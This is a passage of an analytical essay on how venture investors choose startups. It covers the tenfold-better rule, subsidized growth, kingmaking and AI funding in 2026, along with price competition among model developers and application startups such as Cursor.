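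A score at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th was associated with 25 percent more early funding and 49 percent more Series A funding, after allowing for industry and founding year. Being different from other startups was not associated with more funding, and in some tests was associated with less. Investors therefore seem to favour companies that differ from incumbents, which fits the tenfold rule, but they don't seem to avoid startups that resemble each other.

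The score measures how different a startup's description is, not how good its product is. Parihug, which made internet-connected teddy bears that let people hug each other from a distance, scored higher than about 99 percent of the sample. A company whose software did the same thing as an incumbent's but ran ten times faster might score much lower.

The differences in funding are also modest. Guzman and Li built a model from several versions of the score and tested it on pairs of startups, one with early funding and one without. It identified the one with early funding about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every startup in the sample had raised some money, so the study doesn't show what separates funded startups from those that raised nothing. Guzman and Li stress that their results are not causal. Better founders may come up with more unusual ideas and raise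 more money for other reasons.

Startups with high scores were less likely than others to exit in their first few years but more likely to have exited by year ten. The published version of *Measuring Founding Strategy* finds that the advantage appears only after year six. A fund may therefore have to wait years to profit from backing an unusual startup.

### Growth that investors pay for

A startup with enough money can attract customers without a better product by charging less than its costs. Suppose two companies offer equally good taxi apps, and each ride costs $15 to provide. The first has $500 million and charges $10, so it can cover the $5 loss on 100 million rides. The second has $20 million and can match that price for only 4 million rides. After the second company closes, the first raises its price to $18. If it has spent all $500 million, it needs about 167 million rides at the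 new price to earn the money back.

The plan fails if a new competitor can enter at $16. It works only if the survivor's size gives it an advantage that a newcomer lacks, such as enough drivers to shorten passengers' waits. Investors who fund this kind of growth are betting that the company with the most customers will end up with the best product.

O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, argues that Uber and Lyft won in roughly this way. He credits another startup, Sidecar, with the idea of using GPS to match drivers with passengers. Sidecar couldn't raise enough money to win a large share of the market, while Uber and Lyft subsidized rides with billions of dollars of venture capital. In his account, they became profitable only after "massive price increases", and their prices were then no better than the old taxis', and often worse.

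O'Reilly acknowledges that nobody can know what would have happened without the subsidies. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells AI services based on smaller models and would benefit from less concentrated funding. Many passengers found an app much better than phoning for a taxi, so the incumbents may well have faced a far better product. Money seems to have mattered most in deciding which of several similar startups would supply it.

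Investors can't make a company the winner by funding it if they also fund all its competitors. *Capital Market Myopia* (1985), by William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson, describes a boom in hard disk drives, the industry Thiel used as an example of leads that don't last. Between 1977 and 1984, venture firms put almost $400 million into 43 manufacturers. A plan to win a tenth of the market could look sensible on its own, but at most ten companies could achieve it. The combined value of twelve manufacturers that had gone public fell from more than $5 billion in mid-1983 to $1.4 billion by the end of 1984.

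### Crowning AI winners early

Investors in AI startups have recently been accused of trying to choose the winners before customers do. In the TechCrunch article *VCs deploy ‘kingmaking’ strategy to crown AI winners in their infancy*, Temkin (2025) gives the example of DualEntry, whose accounting software is meant to replace older products such as Oracle's NetSuite. In October 2025 the one-year-old company announced a $90 million Series A round at a valuation of $415 million. An investor who had turned it down told Temkin that its annual recurring revenue in August was about $400,000. The article also includes a reply that the true figure was "considerably higher than that".

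If the investor was right, DualEntry's $415 million valuation was about 1,000 times its annual revenue. At the multiple of eight used in an earlier example, that valuation would require revenue of $52 million. The new investors would need an exit of about $6.9 billion to make ten times their money if later rounds diluted their stake by two fifths.

Two rivals also raised large sums. CryptoRank lists rounds of $25 million and $70 million for Rillet and $35 million and $65 million for Campfire, with each company's rounds two months apart. A partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital complained that there was "no new data between rounds". In two months, the second group of investors can hardly have learned much about whether customers would stay.

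One explanation for such rounds is herding. An investor who sees two respected firms back a startup may sensibly put aside her own doubts and join them. The next investor then sees three backers, although the third added no information. Economists call this an information cascade. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws considered this possibility in their AngelList experiment and found that the names of current investors had no clear effect on which startups experienced angels chose to look at. That is some evidence against simple imitation at that stage. The experiment can't rule out imitation in much larger rounds, where investors may worry more about missing a deal.

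Another explanation is that the investment itself makes the startup more likely to win. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues describe an experiment in which AngelList randomly told some job seekers that a startup had a top investor. Those job seekers, including good candidates, showed significantly more interest in the startup than those who weren't told. News that it had recently raised money made no difference. A famous investor can therefore help a startup hire even if its product is no better than its rivals'. Customers may react similarly, since a company choosing accounting software wants a supplier that will still exist in five years.

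Uber and Lyft also received large investments as favourites, but only from their Series C or D rounds onwards, according to All Global News' *VCS Deploy 'Kingmaking' Strategy for AI Startups*. By then investors had several years of evidence about customers. In the accounting example, investors have also picked three favourites in one market. Unless that market has room for all three, the companies may spend much of the $285 million they raised competing with each other, as in the disk-drive boom.

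Some companies, such as developers of the most advanced AI models, do need a lot of money before they can sell anything. In the blog post *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, the investor Calhoun distinguishes them from companies that use large rounds to subsidize growth. When the first product costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a handful of investors inevitably decide who gets to compete.

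*Kingmaking* (Zava, 2026) uses a model to show that doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two thirds of the investors who could fund it. If 90 investors could fund a $100 million run, about 30 could fund one for $200 million and only ten one for $400 million. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) reports that four companies took $188 billion of the $300 billion that venture investors spent in the first quarter of 2026. In Zava's model, a small group of investors chooses better than a large one only if its extra skill outweighs the loss of independent opinions, and that loss is small if investors all think alike anyway.

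The model also separates three reasons why the winning investor may pay a high price. The company may be worth it, the fund may be under pressure to spend its money on time, or the investor may have overlooked that the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the company. Zava expects companies funded under time pressure to fail no more often than others, but to fail later and lose more, because a large initial cheque removes the chance to stop after a small test.

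### When a team or early growth is a good sign

Investors who back people and momentum can reply that they are still looking for a superior product. A startup with two founders and no customers has no product to compare with an incumbent's, so investors have to judge whether the founders are likely to build a better one. In Discovery Loop's seed round, for example, the founders' records were most of what outsiders could assess.

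Zimmerman reports two reasons a strong team might predict success. Talented founders have other options, so their choice of an idea suggests that it is promising. They may also be better at carrying it out. If only the first reason mattered, investors who knew the startup's industry would rely less on the team, because they could judge the idea for themselves. Bernstein found that these investors responded to the team just as strongly as others did. In the published paper, Bernstein and colleagues conclude that choosing startups by their teams is rational.

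The survey by Gompers and colleagues partly supports this reply. Healthcare investors, who can often examine a patent before they invest, were almost three times as likely as IT investors to put the product first. But late-stage investors, who can usually see a finished product, were less likely than early-stage ones to put it first and paid more attention to the business model. So investors don't simply switch from judging the team to judging the product once they can.

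Rational investors can also be poor at predicting which of their investments will succeed, as Kerr and colleagues found at one successful firm. Investors may rely too much on impressive degrees because a degree is easier to check than the ability to build a product.

Early growth can be good evidence that a startup will have a far better product, but only when that growth is hard to buy. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 startups will eventually have such a product, and that 30 of these 50 double their revenue within six months, as do 95 of the other 950. A startup that doubles its revenue then has a 24 percent chance of being one of the 50, compared with 5 percent for a startup picked at random.

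Now suppose investors give all 1,000 startups enough money to sell below cost. The same 30 promising startups double their revenue, but so do 475 of the others. The chance that a startup that doubled its revenue is promising falls to 6 percent, so the next investor learns almost nothing from growth. To learn whether customers prefer the product, that investor would have to see how many stay once the price covers its full cost.

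## Where AI funding goes, and why price competition has not stopped it

US companies working on AI raised about $427 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to totals from PitchBook and NVCA, more than all US startups together had raised in any previous full year. The largest sums went to model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own general-purpose AI models. These companies sell similar products and keep undercutting one another, which should have deterred investors who fear price competition.

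### How much investors put in

Estimates of venture investment in those nine months range from $516 billion to $731 billion. The lowest, from PitchBook and NVCA, covers only the United States, while those from the startup database Crunchbase and the accounting firm KPMG cover the world. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) gives Crunchbase's third-quarter figures, and 虎嗅网's *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the database's nine-month total. KPMG's estimate is the highest, combining $560.4 billion for the first half of the year (KPMG, 2026) with $170.9 billion from its page for the third quarter.

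| Source | Area | First three quarters of 2026 | Third quarter alone | Deals in the third quarter | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook and NVCA | US | $515.8bn | $98.4bn | about 5,012 | 82.7% over three quarters |
| Crunchbase | World | $679bn | $159bn | not given | 64% in the third quarter |
| KPMG | World | $731.3bn | $170.9bn | 8,341 | not given |

The US total was already 44 percent above its previous full-year record, set in 2021, but KPMG's worldwide total was still about $20 billion short of its 2021 record. These totals also change as researchers learn of more deals. KPMG first put the worldwide total for the first quarter at $330.9 billion, according to AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026), then raised it to $332.9 billion in *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026).

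Venture investors put more money into fewer deals. Dominguez (2026), in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3, AI Benchmarks Chase the Wrong Goals*, reports that worldwide venture funding reached $698 billion through the third quarter, while the number of deals fell by 23 percent. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives the same total in *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) and says it is twice that of a year earlier. If both used the same data, the average deal was about 2.6 times as large as the year before.

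The two AI shares in the table look further apart than they are because they cover different periods. In the first half of the year, AI companies raised $355.9 billion of the $412.7 billion invested in US startups, or 86 percent, according to PitchBook and NVCA. For the nine-month share to drop to 82.7 percent, AI's share of US investment in the third quarter must have been only about 70 percent, which is fairly close to Crunchbase's worldwide figure of 64 percent.

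OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the change in US venture investment between quarters. Total investment fell from $267.2 billion in the first quarter, according to PitchBook and NVCA, to about $145 billion in the second and $98 billion in the third. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first quarter, and Anthropic raised $30.6 billion in the first and $65 billion in the second. Without these two companies, investment fell from about $115 billion to $80 billion, then rose to $98 billion. Even without them, AI companies took about 71 percent of US venture money in the first half of the year, compared with the 65.4 percent NVCA (2026) reports for all AI companies in 2025.

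AI's share of funding also depends on which companies count as AI. PitchBook applies the label to Stripe, which processes payments, and Ramp, which provides company payment cards, as well as to OpenAI. Founders have a reason to describe their companies as AI when most of the money is going there. AI's share of deals was much smaller than its share of the money, at 43.2 percent in the first half of the year, and had hardly changed since 2025.

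Rounds of $100 million or more took 56.2 percent of US venture money in 2024, 66.9 percent in 2025 and 87.5 percent in the first half of 2026. Investors still put about as much into smaller rounds as before, with about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. The share going to smaller rounds fell because investors put far more money into the large ones. PitchBook and NVCA also expected more than 10,000 US companies to raise their first venture round in 2026, which would be a record.

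Huxiu's article gives the same 12.5 percent as the share of early-stage companies, which confuses a company's age with the size of its round. A company as young as Discovery Loop can raise more than $1 billion. In the third quarter, half of the money Crunchbase counted went to companies founded since 2022.

### Which kinds of company received it

The next table groups some of the largest rounds of 2026 by what the companies do. All amounts except Discovery Loop's come from AltAssets, International Business Times, Huxiu, and PitchBook and NVCA.

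| Kind of company | Large rounds in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model developers | OpenAI $122bn; Anthropic $30.6bn and $65bn; xAI $20bn; Mistral about $3.5bn |
| Research labs without a product | Safe Superintelligence $5bn; Discovery Loop $1.2bn |
| Computing and power | Crusoe (data centres) $3.9bn |
| Data software | Databricks $5bn |
| Applications of AI | Waymo (driverless taxis) $16bn; Cognition (coding tools) over $2bn |

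The model developers' rounds in this table total about $241 billion, or 36 percent of the money Crunchbase counted worldwide in nine months.

A sample from the third quarter gives a better idea of ordinary deals, because no company raised anything close to OpenAI's $122 billion in that period. Jinqiu, a Chinese venture firm, reviewed 413 rounds that included at least one of 25 US venture investors. According to Huxiu, the rounds totalled about $54 billion, with an average of $137 million and a median of $24 million. Computing and infrastructure raised the most money, at $10.8 billion, followed by defence at $6 billion. Companies that sell AI applications to businesses had the most rounds, 73, and raised $5.2 billion, or about $71 million per round. Companies building models raised $4.9 billion in seven rounds, or almost $700 million per round.

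Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion round is larger than all seven model rounds combined, so Jinqiu must have left it out or counted it under another heading. Jinqiu's sample therefore understates how much went to companies building models.

Investors can avoid the price war between model developers by funding computing companies. A company that rents out AI chips gets paid whichever developer wins, as long as customers can still afford to rent them. KPMG reports that investors were moving beyond models to computing capacity, chips, data centres and energy, partly because they worried that a shortage of these could slow AI's growth. A shortage also lets suppliers raise prices, while competition pushes model developers to cut theirs. Crunchbase counted more than $10 billion of funding in the third quarter for each of data centres, chips and energy.

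Research labs without products are a harder case, because nobody can say whether a product that doesn't exist is ten times better than the incumbent's, and there are no prices to undercut. Safe Superintelligence's founders, for example, set it up in 2024 to build an AI far more capable than people before selling anything. Kerr and colleagues' argument for paying a little to test an unlikely idea doesn't fit very well here, since $5 billion is a lot to pay for a test. Investors in such a lab have little to go on except the founders, the other investors and a belief that the prize is enormous.

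### Investors who also sell to the companies they fund

Funding totals are a poor guide to how venture funds choose companies, because much of the money comes from investors with other aims. Corporations took part in 21.1 percent of US venture deals in the first half of 2026, the lowest share in ten years, but those deals accounted for 82.6 percent of the money invested. For AI deals, the corresponding share of money was 87.9 percent, according to a note by PitchBook's analysts quoted by Huxiu.

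These percentages overstate how much corporations paid, because they count the whole of any round that a corporation joined. Google supplied $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, or 23 percent in total, but all $65 billion counts as a deal with corporate investors. PitchBook and NVCA also note that investors had committed $15 billion of that round earlier. That matches the total from Google and Amazon, so it's probably the same money, which would mean the round raised about $50 billion in new money.

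Even so, the corporations themselves invested large sums. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, according to Huxiu, which lists $30 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and $2 billion for xAI. The total equals about a ninth of the value of all US AI deals in the first half of the year, although some of Nvidia's money may have gone to companies that are outside the US or publicly traded.

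A supplier can profit from an investment that would be a disaster for a venture fund. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's products. If the chip maker's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips, is 70 percent, it earns $7 billion from those orders. It then breaks even if the stake turns out to be worth only $3 billion. In general, the supplier breaks even at a return multiple of

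1 − *s* × *m*,

where *s* is the share of the investment that comes back as extra orders and *m* is the gross margin. Only extra orders count. If the developer would have bought half of those chips anyway, *s* is 0.5 and the supplier needs a multiple of 0.65. The late-stage venture firms in Gompers and colleagues' survey wanted 3.2.

A supplier's investment in its own customer can also make demand look stronger than it is. When a chip maker funds an AI developer, the developer's orders raise the chip maker's sales, which may encourage other investors to fund more developers. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its stake and a large customer.

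An investment by a customer can be more informative than one by a venture fund. Etched, an AI chip company, has announced more than $1 billion in customer contracts. One of its customers, the trading firm Jane Street, invested in the company in July 2026. By August Jane Street had tested the chips, received its first racks of equipment and begun using them, and it then led Etched's next round. Few venture funds could have tested the product as thoroughly. But Jane Street now gains if other customers buy the chips, so they should treat its enthusiasm with some caution.

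Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, in a commentary published with PitchBook and NVCA's figures, compares the largest AI deals, with their very large cheques and long waits, to privately financed infrastructure. She describes a second group of managers who still spread their money over many young companies. Hedge funds, corporations and other investors from outside the venture industry joined 16.7 percent of seed and pre-seed deals in the first half of 2026, but 51.2 percent of deals in the most mature startups. The small rounds, which get about $100 billion a year, are therefore better evidence of how venture funds invest than the record totals are.

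Still, suppliers didn't provide all the money that model developers raised. The other investors had no chips to sell, so they must have had some reason to expect a profit.

### How far rivals undercut each other

Model developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The price per token can be misleading, because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens to fix a software bug, while another costs $2 per million and uses 1.5 million. The fix costs $2 with the first model and $3 with the second, even though the second costs a fifth as much per token.

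Failures widen the cost gap between the two models. Suppose an attempt to fix a bug costs $2 with the first model, which succeeds 90 percent of the time, and $3 with the second, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. If every failure is retried, a fixed bug costs an average of $2.22 with the first and $5 with the second. A falling price per token therefore doesn't prove that customers are paying less for the work, since they may be using models that use more tokens to reason through each answer.

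Cost per task is the better measure, and the developers do undercut each other on it. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked it third overall in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding tool, Gemini 4 Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 and cost about half as much per task.

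Meta's Muse Ember, released in the same month, is far cheaper but much weaker. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 36 points on a general index of ability, compared with 44 for Meta's larger Muse Wonder, which costs about fifty times as much per task. Fable 5.2 scored 65. Muse Ember competes with the leading models only on tasks that don't need their extra ability, whereas Gemini 4 Neon competes with them directly.

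Even models with equal scores may not do equally good work. Dominguez mentions a review of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a widely used coding test, which found scoring defects in 45.5 percent of its tasks. A customer who switches to a cheaper model with a similar score may find that it does worse on their own code.

If customers saw no difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2, Bertrand's model would apply, and neither Google nor Anthropic would recover what it had spent on training. Google could bear this for years, because it earns large profits from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on their investors.

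### Whether lower prices bring in more money

One reason to fund a price war is that lower prices may increase total spending, which happens if the elasticity of demand is above 1. The evidence is mixed. According to Ramp's index, 55.9 percent of businesses used AI in September 2026, and that share was still rising, but spending per company was levelling off.

If the cost of a task halved and the average company's spending stayed the same, companies would be buying twice as many tasks, which means their elasticity would be 1. Total spending would then grow only because more companies were starting to use AI. If every remaining business started using it and spent as much as the others, total spending would rise by 79 percent and then stop growing. That is decent growth, but hardly enough to justify the valuations of companies that investors expect to grow for many years.

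The average may understate growth, though, because new users usually spend little at first, which pulls it down even if older users are spending more. Ramp's index also leaves out consumers. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

OpenAI's models could do much more than a year earlier, so people would have bought more even at the old price. A price elasticity calculated from that revenue growth would count those extra sales as a response to the lower price. For example, if the price had halved over the year, a tripling of revenue would imply an elasticity of about 2.6, which would be too high.

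Highly elastic demand also doesn't guarantee a profit, because rivals can still push prices down to cost, as they did with solar panels. Growing demand explains why investors fund model developers only if there is also some reason a developer will keep part of what customers spend as profit.

### Paying more for the best model

Customers may pay a premium for the best model because the model is cheap compared with the people who use it. Suppose a programmer costs a company $100 an hour, and a coding task costs $4 with the best model and $2 with a cheaper one. The best model is worth the extra $2 if it saves the programmer at least 72 seconds. That saving would justify paying twice the price, even though such a small improvement would not satisfy the tenfold rule.

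Charging more for a better model only works when somebody is waiting for the answer or has to correct the mistakes. A company that uses a model to sort ten million customer emails overnight cares much less about small differences in quality. If two models both sort well enough, it will choose the cheaper one and save a lot of money. So a developer with the best model can charge more for difficult work while losing simple work to cheaper products like Muse Ember.

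A premium like this lasts only as long as the lead, and leads among model developers are short. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October. Three weeks later, when Google released Gemini 4 Neon, two rivals' models were ahead of it. A developer has to keep spending on new models to stay near the top, even after it has found customers.

Customers also seem to find it easy to use several AI developers at once. In Ramp's index, 43.8 percent of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Since only 55.9 percent used AI, at least 28.5 percent must have been paying both, which is more than half of the businesses that used AI. A company that already has both contracts can move work from one to the other much more easily than it could replace its accounting software, although some of these companies may have departments that prefer different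 products and might resist a change.

### Betting on a winner

Investors may accept losses now because they expect one developer to dominate later, in which case they are paying for a chance to own part of the winner. After their latest rounds, Anthropic was worth $965 billion and OpenAI $852 billion, and SpaceX paid $250 billion for xAI early in 2026. Suppose only one company ends up worth anything, and each company's investors want to triple their money on average. Ignoring dilution, they need their company's chance of winning to be three times the valuation at which they invested, divided by the winner's eventual value.

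| Company | Price paid | Chance needed if the winner is worth $5 trillion | If the winner is worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965bn | 58% | 29% |
| OpenAI | $852bn | 51% | 26% |
| xAI | $250bn | 15% | 8% |
| Total | $2,067bn | 124% | 62% |

If the winner is worth $5 trillion, the chances of winning that investors need add up to more than 100 percent, so at least some of them have paid too much. At $10 trillion the prices could make sense, with a 38 percent chance left over for Google, Meta and everybody else. Investors who are content to double their money would need smaller chances. The prices could therefore make sense, but only if the winner is larger than almost any company in history, or if there are several very large winners.

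The pattern of funding is also hard to reconcile with the expectation of a single winner. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more in the third quarter, up from 16 in the second and 14 in the first. Five of the eight that raised at least $3 billion were no more than four years old, and most of the eight were AI labs or data-centre companies. If investors were sure that Anthropic or OpenAI would take the whole market, they would have little reason to fund new labs. Perhaps different investors are backing different winners, as they did with disk-drive makers in the early 1980s.

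### Losses, a listing and a fall in share prices

OpenAI's accounts give the strongest reason to think that investors have made a mistake. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so it would have needed about twice the revenue, with no extra spending, to break even. By the end of November, its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI, however, says it is growing rapidly.

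If the company sold its products for less than they cost to run, every new customer made its loss larger. If most of the loss came from training new models, the company might already be earning something on each sale, as a drug company does while it pays for research. The published figures don't show which is the case. But a developer that stops training falls behind within months, so training new models is close to a running cost.

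Huxiu reports that OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Anthropic went public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below $83 within a week, as Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By December 4, they were about 45 percent above the offer price.

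The listing is evidence that suppliers' motives are not the only reason investors value Anthropic highly. Stock market investors don't sell chips or cloud computing to Anthropic, yet they valued the company at far more than its private investors had in May. They did so during a bad autumn for AI shares. On November 5 the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies fell by 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

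A share price that can fall below $83 and then climb to about $120 within two weeks is too volatile to be a precise estimate of a company's value. Results from earlier listings suggest waiting longer before judging. Of the ten largest US technology listings before 2026, only three were trading above their starting price a year later, according to PitchBook and NVCA. Cerebras, an AI chip maker, opened at more than double its offer price in 2026 but had fallen below it by mid-year.

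Lenders were more worried than shareholders. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had bonds yielding 15 percent in October, while its plans depended on borrowing at closer to 6 percent, according to an analysis that Dominguez summarises. The difference would add $90 million a year in interest on each new $1 billion borrowed. Firmus, another data-centre company, withdrew a listing that it had hoped would value it at $30 billion. Companies that supply computing avoid the price war between developers, but they carry heavy debts, and their largest customers are paying them partly with investors' money.

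### What the four explanations predicted

Investors funded several AI developers whose leads lasted weeks, whereas the tenfold rule would have favored developers with a large and lasting lead. That counts against the rule as a way of choosing between AI developers. The rule does better if the incumbent is a person doing the work by hand, because a model that fixes a bug in minutes for $4 may well be ten times cheaper than a programmer who takes half a day. By that comparison, AI as a whole passes the test, but investors still need another reason to prefer one AI developer to another.

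Investors paid very high prices for anything that might become enormous, as fund arithmetic would lead one to expect. PitchBook and NVCA expected the listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to produce more value than all US venture exits since 2000. Late investors' multiples are modest, though. Those who bought Anthropic shares in the $65 billion round had a little more than twice their money on paper by December 4, while those who had invested about three months earlier had roughly five times theirs. To return ten times the price of the later round, Anthropic would have to be worth at least $9.65 trillion. A late investor in a company like this is making a different bet from a seed fund that hopes one startup will pay for all the others. Many venture funds own no part of any of the three companies.

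People who feared price competition expected investors to avoid model developers, and they were wrong about the funding. Price competition may still keep profits low, as they predicted. Clean-energy investors also kept putting in money for years before their losses became clear, and OpenAI's third-quarter results are what one would expect if competition kept its prices too low to cover its research. AI differs from clean energy in that total spending on it is growing fast, so the warning about cheap products in contracting markets doesn't apply.

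If investors mostly follow people and momentum, they should pay for founders' records before there is a product and raise their offers quickly once others are interested. Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop fit the first prediction. Anthropic's valuation before new money went from $350 billion to $900 billion in about three months, which is consistent with the second. The median US company raising a Series A in the first half of 2026 was valued at $83 million before new money if it worked on AI, and $44 million if it didn't. AI startups may have been growing faster, which would justify the higher price. The labs with nothing to sell are better evidence that investors follow people and momentum, because they had no growth for investors to pay for.

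## Which products built on other companies' models get funded

An application startup pays a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use its models and builds a product on them, such as a program that drafts contracts. The investment firm ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 software executives for its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), and close to two thirds of the companies were building AI applications.

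Startups that build on other companies' models avoid the cost of training a general-purpose model, but the model's supplier may launch the same product, incumbents can add the feature to software that customers already have, and other startups can copy it quickly with AI coding tools. An investor who compares the product only with last year's software may overlook these competitors.

### When the supplier becomes a rival

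Anysphere's coding tool Cursor did well at first partly because it wasn't tied to one model. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had reached programmers earlier, but Cursor added features faster and could use any company's models, according to *2025* (2025), the venture firm Menlo Ventures' study of AI spending. When Anthropic released a model in mid-2024 that was especially good at coding, Cursor offered it immediately, while Copilot depended on Microsoft's choice of partners.

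In February 2025 Anthropic launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. Cursor was best known for helping programmers write code faster, but Claude Code could write the code itself from an instruction, and it was cheaper. Garfinkle (2026) explains in *Cursor's crossroads* that Cursor in effect pays retail prices for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

The table combines revenue figures from Garfinkle, *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (Asplund, 2026), and *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition* (Lazarus, 2026).

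| Coding tool | Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | $400m in November 2024 |
| Cursor | Anysphere | $100m at the end of 2024, $2bn in February 2026, $4bn by June 2026 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | $2.5bn in February 2026 |
| Codex | OpenAI | $1bn in January 2026 |

Claude Code overtook Cursor within a year, but Cursor kept growing because the whole market was growing. Menlo estimates that businesses spent $550 million on AI coding tools in 2024 and $4 billion in 2025. Many of the developers Garfinkle spoke to used both products.

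Growth also raised Cursor's model bill. IDC (2026), a market research firm, points out that revenue can grow faster than gross margin when every extra use goes through the same expensive models. Anthropic and OpenAI also influence how quickly Cursor's product improves. Cursor has been training its own model since 2025, but avoiding that expense was one of the main attractions of using other companies' models.

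Investors still put $3.3 billion into Cursor in 2025, the year Claude Code came out, and its valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $29.3 billion. By March 2026 one of its backers was telling Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business". Three months later SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Ignoring dilution, investors who had bought in at the $2.5 billion valuation received SpaceX shares worth 24 times their money, and those who had bought in at $29.3 billion about doubled theirs.

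So investors can make a lot of money from a product that has already lost its lead. But few startups will find a buyer like SpaceX, whose shares had risen from $135 to $192 in the days before the deal. SpaceX wanted to improve its own models with Cursor's data on how programmers work. A PitchBook analyst told Lazarus that the purchase was also an easy way to stop a rival from getting Cursor.

### Ten times better than last year's software

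Much of an application's advantage over older software may come from the model, which its rivals can also use. Suppose a new model makes invoice software eight times as fast as last year's, and a startup's own design multiplies that speed by another 1.25. The startup's product is then ten times as fast as the old software (8 × 1.25). A rival that connects the same model to a plain screen has a product eight times as fast as the old software, so the startup's product is only 1.25 times as fast as the rival's.

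If the next model is twice as fast, the startup's product will be 20 times faster than the old software and its rival's 16 times faster, so the startup's will still be 1.25 times faster than its rival's. If the next model can also do by itself whatever the startup's design added, that lead will disappear, although both products will be far better than anything customers had two years earlier. A startup can therefore pass the tenfold test and still have no advantage over a competitor using the same model.

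An incumbent can hurt a startup even more by giving the feature away. Suppose the startup's product saves a customer $1,000 a month, and a free update to the customer's accounting program saves $800 of that. The startup can now charge at most $200 a month, and less if the customer dislikes running two programs. PitchBook (2026) describes business software as a contest between incumbents that embed AI in their products and challengers that start with it.

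Copying a product has also become easier. Eze Vidra, who runs a small early-stage fund, writes in VC Cafe's *Is Anything Fundable Anymore, Apart From Deeptech?* (2026) that code no longer protects a company if a small team can build a credible product in a weekend. Novitske, who invests in African technology companies, writes in *I'm a VC who bets on AI* (2026) that she fears AI will succeed so well that it makes the business models of her companies irrelevant.

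Customers seem fairly willing to try new AI products. In Menlo's survey of about 500 US business buyers, 47 percent of the AI purchases that companies seriously explored reached everyday use, compared with 25 percent for conventional software. Cursor earned $200 million before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. This willingness makes it easier for a startup to win customers without a tenfold advantage, but those customers may be just as willing to try a competitor's product next.

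### What investors say they have stopped funding

Vidra argues that investors have given up only on "thin software", such as a dashboard for somebody else's data, a prettier interface for a job that a model can do, or a general AI assistant with no data or customers of its own, built for some profession. He had recently spoken to the head of a billion-dollar fund who had made no investments by mid-May 2026.

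Guru Chahal of Lightspeed told Quartz around the start of the year that look-alike applications had fallen out of favour, especially chatbots with no specific use and no special way of reaching customers. Cecilia Ma of Norrsken expected startups to struggle if they competed only on speed to market, because building AI tools had become so cheap. Fritjofsson and Sellers of the venture firm Creandum think that startups with no strong brand, switching costs or economies of scale will lose business to both model developers and cheaper rivals.

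What they want instead is some form of defensibility. Vidra thinks the strongest software companies will have at least one of five advantages:

- they keep the official record of something, such as a company's accounts;
- customers rely on them for work that can't stop;
- they have data that others can't get;
- they control how the product reaches customers;
- they can charge for results or usage instead of for each user.

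These five vary widely in strength. A rival may need years to collect comparable data but can copy a pricing plan in an afternoon. Most founders could also claim at least one of the five, since almost every business product matters to somebody's work.

Fritjofsson and Sellers suggest a better test, which is to ask what the startup would still own if OpenAI or Anthropic launched the same feature tomorrow. They say investors are turning to robotics, defence, biotech and new kinds of computing, where a competitor would need more than a better model to copy the product. This advice is mostly about whether a lead can last, which the tenfold rule only partly addresses, and none of it mentions a tenfold improvement.

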